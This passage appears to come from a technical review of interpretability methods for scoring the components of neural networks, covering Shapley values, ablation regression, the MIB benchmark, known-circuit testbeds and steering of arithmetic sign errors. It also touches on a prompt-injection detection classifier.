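Ghorbani and Zou also used the values to repair a network that classified faces as male or female. They scored its filters by their effect on accuracy across a balanced set of faces, then removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on the faces of Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%.

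The first shortcut works because large networks stop working long before most of their components are removed. Because of this fragility, heads A and B no longer score the same when they are redundant as when both are needed. Suppose that removing any tenth of a large network's components makes it useless, so that later removals do no further damage. If the network needs only one of the two heads, removing A does damage only when B is already gone and the network still works, which happens in 0.5% of removal orders. If it needs both, removing A does damage whenever A goes before B and within the first tenth, which happens in 9.5% of orders. Heads that need each other therefore score 19 times as high as redundant heads, even though removing either pair does the same damage.

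Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied Shapley values to the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its 32 layers has eight experts, which are alternative MLP networks, two of which process each token. The team measured how much each of the 256 experts contributed to arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. They sampled 1,000 orders of the experts, which required testing up to 256,000 versions of the model, and the analysis took almost nine days on one processor.

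One expert near the bottom of the network mattered for every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy, initially 87.8%, by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer had little effect. The team also tested the arithmetic scores on mathematical word problems, where the intact model's accuracy was about 65%. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced accuracy to zero, whereas removing the 70 lowest-scoring ones reduced it by only 14%, about as much as removing one high-scoring expert.

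Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual scores cannot show whether two experts' functions overlap. They suggest also analysing pairs, but leave this to future work.

### Regression on random ablations

An approach that takes less computation is to ablate many random subsets of components and fit a linear model to the results. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, predict a network's output as a constant plus a fixed contribution from each component that is not ablated. Each ablated subset, or mask, provides information about all the components.

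They used between 50,000 and 200,000 masks for image models with 2,306 to 82,944 components. They tested the fit by using it to predict the effects of masks left out of the fitting. For ResNet-50, with 5% of its 22,720 filters removed at a time, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true results. Adding up the effects of single ablations gave a correlation of only 0.34.

The fitted scores do better partly because they measure each component's effect in a network that is already damaged. But even with a correlation of 0.65, they explain only about 42% of the variance. The rest comes from interactions between components and from errors in estimating the scores.

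How much such a regression detects of a redundant pair depends on the share of components that each mask removes. If each mask ablates every head independently with probability $q$, then with enough masks the estimated effect of removing A is

$$\text{either is enough: } q \qquad\qquad \text{both are needed: } 1 - q$$

In the first case, removing A matters only if the mask also removes B, and in the second only if it leaves B in place. At $q = 0.5$ both estimates are 1/2. Averaging either estimate over all $q$ from 0 to 1 also gives 1/2, the Shapley value. At $q = 0.02$, however, A scores 0.02 in the first case, where it is redundant, and 0.98 in the second, almost the same as under single ablation.

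### A few hundred masks

Shah and colleagues used more masks than there were components. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University needed far fewer, because they assumed that only a few heads matter for a given ability. For $M$ masks, let $y_m$ be the model's accuracy under mask $m$, and let $\Phi_{mj}$ be 1 if that mask ablates head $j$ and 0 otherwise. They estimated the effects $x_j$ by minimising

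$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(y_m - b - \sum_j \Phi_{mj}\,x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|$$

where $b$ is the accuracy without ablation. The second term penalises every nonzero effect and so pushes most of them to zero. This method, called the Lasso, can find a few large effects even when there are more heads than masks.

The team tested six Llama and Qwen models with 512 to 1,920 heads on mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming. They used 100 or 200 masks for each, ablating 1–5% of the heads in each mask and balancing them so that every head was ablated about equally often. Removing the five highest-scoring heads for mathematics lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 23 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. Average accuracy on four general tests fell by no more than 1.3 points.

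They compared the method with two searches that ablate one head at a time. The repeated search removes the most important head, scores all the others again, and continues until it has chosen five. The single search scores the heads only once. The table gives the drop in performance after removing the five chosen heads from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Tests of the model | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
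|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated search | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Single search | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Random masks | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

The random masks did about as well as the single search on mathematics and code, better on swearing and worse on rhyming. But the count of tests doesn't include those used to find good settings. The team recommends starting with 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of three ablation rates. If no masks are reused, that takes 1,800 tests, more than the single search takes.

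An independent study of arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B supports part of the result. It had found one head that attends to the first number in a sum and another that attends to the second, and the random masks identified both. But many of the other choices of heads were unstable. With 100 masks, the method found on average only half of the single search's top two heads and a third of its top five.

### What the additive model misses

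The regression treats interactions between heads as noise. With 100 masks that each remove 2% of the heads, there is about a 96% chance that no mask removes both heads in a given pair. If those two heads are redundant, the data will then contain no sign of it. The repeated search can also miss redundant heads, because both score zero in the first round, and a zero score does not lead the search to remove either one.

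The mathematics results may also reflect interactions among the chosen heads. When the team removed the five heads from Llama-3.1-8B in order of importance, the score fell by 28.1 points with the first and by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 with the others. Each of the last three drops was larger than the one before, which should not happen if the effects add up and the ranking is right. Errors in the ranking could also explain this pattern, so it is only weak evidence of interactions.

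The team argues that finding a few important heads does not require modelling interactions between heads. As evidence, they compared their method with ProxySPEX, which estimates those interactions. With 300 tests, their method found five heads whose removal lowered mathematics accuracy by 41.1 points. ProxySPEX used 500 tests on just three layers, and removing the five heads it found lowered accuracy by 41.9 points. This supports using the additive method to find heads that matter individually, but it does not show whether low-scoring heads can be safely deleted together.

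Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, tested a similar ranking by keeping only the highest-scoring groups of heads. One copy of the model Qwen3-4B read a question and passed its stored keys and values to a second copy, which wrote the answer. The team scored the first copy's 1,152 heads with 200 random masks, then added up the scores of heads that share keys and values to rank the 288 groups. They then set the stored values of all but the top groups to zero.

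When the second copy could not read the question itself, accuracy stayed low even with the top 150 groups. On school mathematics, accuracy reached 83.4% with 250 groups and 88.0% with all 288. Many low-scoring groups were therefore important together. Interactions may not fully explain this result, because the researchers scored heads by ablating their outputs but tested groups by deleting stored keys and values.

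When the second copy could also read the question, the top ten groups gave an accuracy of 88.3% and ten random groups gave 88.4%, so the ranking made no difference. But with 50 groups, choosing by rank gave 87.6%, compared with 60.5% for choosing at random.

The results for random groups are hard to reconcile with an additive model. If the groups' effects added up, the average accuracy of random selections would change linearly with the number of groups. Instead, it fell from 88.4% with ten groups to 60.5% with 50, although all 288 together gave 91.7%. Chen and colleagues therefore use the regression only to rank heads roughly, and do not claim that the heads contribute independently.

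## How importance scores are tested

Researchers usually validate an importance score by ablation, removing the components it ranks highly and checking that the output gets worse. But ablation is also a way of scoring components, so this check partly compares one score with another. For example, Kramár and colleagues' comparison of attribution patching with activation patching shows that gradients are a good substitute for patching and take less compute, but it doesn't show that patching measures importance. A method that scored components by their direct effects would do badly in that comparison.

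Another common check is agreement with a published circuit. *IBCircuit* (2026) counts a component of GPT-2 small as correctly classified if the canonical circuit for the task contains it. By this standard, its method did better than the others on the names task but worse than ACDC on the greater-than task. However, the names circuit came from patching and ablation, and some of its heads are uncertain, so a method that improved on it would lose points where the two differed.

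A test is more informative if it uses something that was not used to compute the score, such as joint ablations, a network whose circuit is known, a random control, or a different kind of intervention.

### A shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for comparing methods on the same tasks. The tasks are the names task, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, a set of school science questions split into an easy and a hard part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and each is used only on tasks it can do reasonably well.

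Every prompt has a fixed contrasting prompt. A method scores the connections of the network on training prompts, and the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 50%. Everything outside the circuit takes its value from the contrasting prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference between the right answers to the two prompts, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

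$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0 and one that matches the full network scores 1.

Earlier studies had used faithfulness for two purposes, finding the components that help with a task and finding all those that affect it. Mueller and colleagues gave each purpose its own measure. With $C_k$ as the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections,

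$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) is better, as is a lower CMD (circuit-model distance). The two metrics can rank circuits differently when one component is a suppressor. In the small network, P outputs 2 and the suppressor R outputs −1, so a circuit of both matches the full output of 1 and has a faithfulness of 1. A circuit of P alone has a faithfulness of 2, so it scores better on CPR but worse on CMD than the circuit that keeps R.

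The table gives the CMD for some of the methods, along with a test on a network whose circuit is known.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, multiple choice | Llama, hard science | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| The same, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
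| The same, gradients averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | | 0.74 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over the inputs did best on average on both measures. It even beat activation patching of each connection, which it is meant to approximate. Activation patching came first for GPT-2 small on the names task but did far worse for Qwen. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it, since it is so slow. They also point out that it measures the effect of removing each connection alone, while the benchmark removes many together. Single ablations have the same weakness when heads are redundant.

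The benchmark is still partly circular. Attribution patching scored worse with mean or optimal ablation than with contrasting prompts, but the benchmark evaluates every circuit with contrasting prompts, which favours methods that also use them to find circuits. Circuits made of whole components scored poorly partly because keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections.

Small circuits also have little effect on the two integrals, because half of the range of $k$ lies between 50% and 100% of the connections. If a method's circuits recovered nothing until they contained 2% of the connections and everything from 5% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.03, as good as most of the leading scores for GPT-2 small. Li and Janson's circuit for the names task has 1,000 of 32,491 connections, or about 3%, which is between those two limits. A method can therefore have a CMD of 0.03 even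 if its circuits are very poor at the sizes a person could hope to understand.

### Later results on the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new methods that three teams submitted to a competition later in 2025. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and got a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small on the names task, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over the inputs.

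Another team noticed that a connection's score can be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another. They resampled the training data, dropped connections whose scores had unstable signs, and reserved a fixed share of each circuit for connections with positive scores. Their method had a CMD between 0.01 and 0.04 on the names task in all four models. But on multiple choice with Llama, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary edge attribution patching. That task has only 110 training prompts, which may be too few for the method.

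The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Their CMD on the names task (lower is better) was 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.57 for Qwen, so the method's success on GPT-2 small, the most studied model, did not extend to Qwen.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested the relevance propagation rules from *RelP* on Llama 3.1. The rules had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second-best on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its own method with Matryoshka Attribution and attributed most of the latter's lead in CPR on the benchmark to overshoot, which happens when a circuit leaves out suppressors. On the paper's own tasks, Matryoshka Attribution had the best CPR for faithfulness but the worst CMD. Because the ranking of methods depends on the measure, *CircuitKIT* reports several measures separately.

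### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can count how many of a circuit's parts a method has found only if they know the true circuit. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers whose circuits are known in advance. Of these, 85 follow short programs and one follows a simplified version of the names circuit.

The tool Tracr can translate such a program into a transformer, but most of the weights are zero, so a method tuned on that network might fail on an ordinary one. Gupta and colleagues instead trained transformers to imitate the programs. They assigned each step of a program to a head or an MLP layer. During training, they replaced a component's activation with its value on another input, made the same replacement at the matching step of the program, and penalised the transformer if the two outputs differed.

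They also replaced the activations of components with no assigned step and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, a network can produce correct outputs while still using those components. If the program computes $3x + 2$, for example, one component might do this as intended while two others add $x$ and $-x$. These additions cancel, so the output is right, but changing either of the extra components alters it. The team trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until both kinds of replacement had the intended result on every validation input.

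On these models, ACDC was clearly better than a method that learns which whole components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had not settled which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching came close to ACDC when it used integrated gradients, but did poorly when it used a single gradient.

Mueller and colleagues trained a network of this kind for the names task and used it for the last column of their table. Each number in that column is the probability that a true connection gets a higher score than a false one, so 0.5 is chance. Activation patching got 0.28, so it usually ranked true connections below false ones. This result comes from one small network, and the shortage of examples may again partly explain it. Still, it is the most direct evidence in the benchmark that exact single ablations can produce a bad ranking.

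Known circuits are a limited test because each network does only one task, whereas a head in a language model may do many. The training also allows components outside the circuit to add a constant to the output, so zero ablation could make them look like part of the circuit.

### The same circuit under different ablations

Miller and colleagues warned in 2024 that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to seemingly unimportant details of the ablation, so a score depends on the test as well as the circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the differences can be by measuring the faithfulness of four circuits for the names task in GPT-2 small with three kinds of ablation.

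| Circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Edge pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Edge pruning learns which connections to keep. Its circuit is the furthest from the full model under mean ablation and the closest under resample ablation. Zhang and colleagues chose its size using resample ablation, which gives it some advantage under that method. But the circuit found by hand also drops from 0.96 to 0.64 without any change to its heads.

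They mainly tested whether circuits explain a model's mistakes. They separated the prompts that the model answers correctly from those on which it ranks the wrong name higher, and counted how often each circuit picked the same name as the model. With mean ablation, the four circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. Picking one of the two names at random would match half of the errors.

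Average faithfulness can't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors, because errors are rare. The model made 225 errors on a test set of 26,000 prompts, and the hand-found circuit reproduced 14.2% of them. Zhang and colleagues then restored some of the heads the circuit leaves out, each only at chosen positions in the sentence. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, while its agreement with the correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did worse. Heads that hardly matter for average performance can therefore determine which answers the model gets wrong.

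Errors are also harder to reproduce because the model's preference is often weak when it is wrong, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit reverses it. The team therefore compared errors with correct answers on which the model's preference was equally weak. On the hard science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama's connections reproduced 54.9% of the errors and 46.7% of these comparable correct answers, so errors were no longer harder to reproduce. On the names task, they were still harder to reproduce for every circuit.

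### Testing what a component does

A faithful circuit contains enough of the right components, but its faithfulness does not confirm claims about what those components do. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests such claims. The researcher states which features of the input each component depends on. She then replaces the component's output with its output on another input that shares those features, and does the same for everything that feeds into it. A component that supposedly doesn't matter can take its output from any input. If the claims are right, these replacements should not lower the model's average performance.

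If the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small pass on only the position of the repeated name, their outputs should be interchangeable between sentences that repeat different names in the same positions. Wang and colleagues made essentially this replacement when they took the word signal from a random name. The logit difference fell, so the heads pass on more than position. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the same logic to test the simple account of induction heads.

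Vague claims pass this test more easily than precise ones. If the claim is that every component depends on the entire input, the researcher cannot replace anything, so performance cannot fall. A good result is therefore stronger evidence for the claim when the claim allowed the researcher to replace more.

Researchers also have to decide how large a drop must be before it counts against a circuit. In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests for three requirements: the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Circuits built into a model met these requirements, while circuits researchers had discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

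### Random controls

A simple control is to compare a circuit with random sets of the same number of components. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) does this for a small transformer that classifies jets, the narrow sprays of particles produced in collisions. The model has to distinguish top-quark jets from jets that come from lighter quarks and gluons. Performance is the probability that it scores a random top-quark jet higher than a random jet of the other kind, so 0.5 is chance. The full model reaches 0.979.

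In one test, the 16 attention heads in a model's main layers were ranked by zero ablation, and the top six were kept as the circuit. With the other ten set to zero, the model still scored 0.953, or 97.3% of its full performance. But 200 random sets of six heads scored 0.869 on average, or 89% of full performance, and eight of them (4%) did at least as well as the circuit. At that rate, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets of six would do so. The circuit is clearly better than a typical set, but this result doesn't show that it is the one the model uses.

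Rai and Ganguly also trained the model with five random seeds and found nearly the same ranking each time. The two top heads had average scores of 1.49 and 1.47, with standard deviations of about 0.05. It is surprising that the same numbered heads ranked highest, because heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, and the same function should often end up in a different head when the initial weights are independent. If the five runs shared some of their initial weights, their agreement would be weaker evidence.

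Adding the six heads one at a time showed that the best head alone reaches 88.6% of full performance, about as much as an average random set of six. The fifth head raised performance from 0.909 to 0.947, more than any of the three before it. Its contribution probably depends on the heads already added. The study did not test whether all six heads are necessary.

Their path patching scores should be read more cautiously. Each score is the change caused by restoring a head, divided by the change caused by corrupting the input. The corruption moved the average logit difference by only 0.068, from 0.021 to 0.089, so dividing by it turns modest effects into large scores. The top head's score of 4.25 corresponds to a change of about 0.29. A second way of corrupting the input gave the same pattern of positive and negative scores, which is stronger evidence for the directions of the effects than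 for their sizes.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) used a weaker design to validate a score for a classifier that detects prompt injections, texts written to make a language model ignore its instructions. For head $h$ in layer $k$ the score is

$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\, C_{k,h}\, \alpha_k$$

where $\Delta_{k,h}$ is the head's direct contribution to the decision, $C_{k,h}$ its share of the layer's attention output and $\alpha_k$ the layer's share of what all the attention layers contribute. The two shares use the same proximity measure as information flow routes.

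In one test, ablating the six heads with the highest combined scores on correctly detected attacks lowered F1, which combines the fraction of attacks caught with the fraction of alarms that are right, by 0.014 from about 0.91. Ablating the six heads chosen by direct contribution alone lowered it by 0.009, and ablating the six chosen by share alone lowered it by 0.007. For harmless prompts, ablating the heads chosen by direct contribution alone lowered F1 by 0.015, more than the 0.009 for those chosen by the combined score.

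The study did not ablate random heads as a control, so it cannot show whether ablating six arbitrary heads would have done as much damage. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the effects were small because other heads compensated, but the score might also have picked unimportant heads, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The effects were also not specific to the kind of prompt the heads were chosen for. Ablating the six heads chosen for harmless prompts made the classifier miss 138 more attacks but misjudge only nine more harmless prompts. The paper's conclusion claims more than the results support, because they favor the combined score over its parts in only one of the two groups.

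### Predicting other interventions

A score that locates where a model does something might also show where to intervene to change that behavior, which can be tested by editing the model. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in the middle MLP layers, partly so that they could edit them there. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing does not predict at which layers such edits succeed.

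In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) asked the same question about mistakes in mathematics. They studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. One such error led Qwen-2.5-72B to compute a determinant as 323 instead of 83. The study covers five models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on 4 × 4 determinants and integration by parts. The researchers replayed each solution up to the sign and measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the opposite sign's logit.

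The researchers used 1,000 cases to choose components and finalized their predictions before scoring another 2,253. The table gives the average change in the wrong sign's lead on the new determinant errors.

| Model | Strongest single head | Strongest single MLP layer | Five MLP layers together | Five random MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 |
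| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Phi-4-14B | not tested | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 |

In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, ablating the chosen layers together had a much larger effect than ablating any one of them alone, and a larger effect than ablating the 40 random sets did on average. For Llama's integration errors, ablating the chosen layers lowered the lead from 14.61 to 7.52. In Phi, ablating the random sets did more damage than ablating the chosen one, which would have gone unnoticed without the control. Ablating an MLP layer removed only the part of its output along a direction that separates plus from minus, while ablating a single head removed its whole output, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

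No single head accounted for the errors. On the new cases, ablating one head lowered the lead by at most 0.45, for a Gemma head on integration, and none of these ablations changed a wrong sign into a right one. Agarwal and colleagues state that no head exceeded 0.46 on either set, but they also report a drop of 1.01 for a Gemma head on the first set. Ablating all the Gemma heads that seemed to push the wrong sign in integration lowered the lead by 1.64 on the first set and 0.80 on the new cases. Removing the MLP layers lowered it more on both sets.

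The evidence about heads is also limited because the team tested only five to twelve candidates per model. They chose these mainly by their direct contributions to the logits, which their own results show is an unreliable method. One Phi head had the largest direct contribution of all, but ablating it lowered the lead by only 0.46 on the first set of determinants, and the effect disappeared when they repeated the test. The Gemma heads had direct contributions of almost zero, yet ablating them changed the lead through later layers. Untested heads could have similar indirect effects.

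The team tried to change the signs by subtracting the direction for "minus" from the outputs of the chosen layers. At the highest strength, this reversed between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs in the new cases, depending on the model and task. A random direction of the same size reversed one of 923. Phi had the lowest reversal rate, about 4% on both tasks. Yet the wrong sign's lead usually peaked late in Phi's network. Among errors where that sign had a clear final lead, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 97% of the determinants and all of the integrals, compared with 72% and 70% in Gemma.

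However, "the last quarter" defines a location only loosely. In Phi, it covers about ten layers, while around 15 layers support the sign. Phi's wrong signs also had a median lead of 17.8 logits on determinants, so even a large push might not reverse them. Joint ablation was also an unreliable guide. Removing Mistral's five layers had little effect, but subtracting the direction reversed a third of its wrong minus signs in determinants and three-quarters of those in integrals.

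In Llama, the subtraction also reversed 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants, but none of the 72 correct plus signs, so its effect was not limited to errors.
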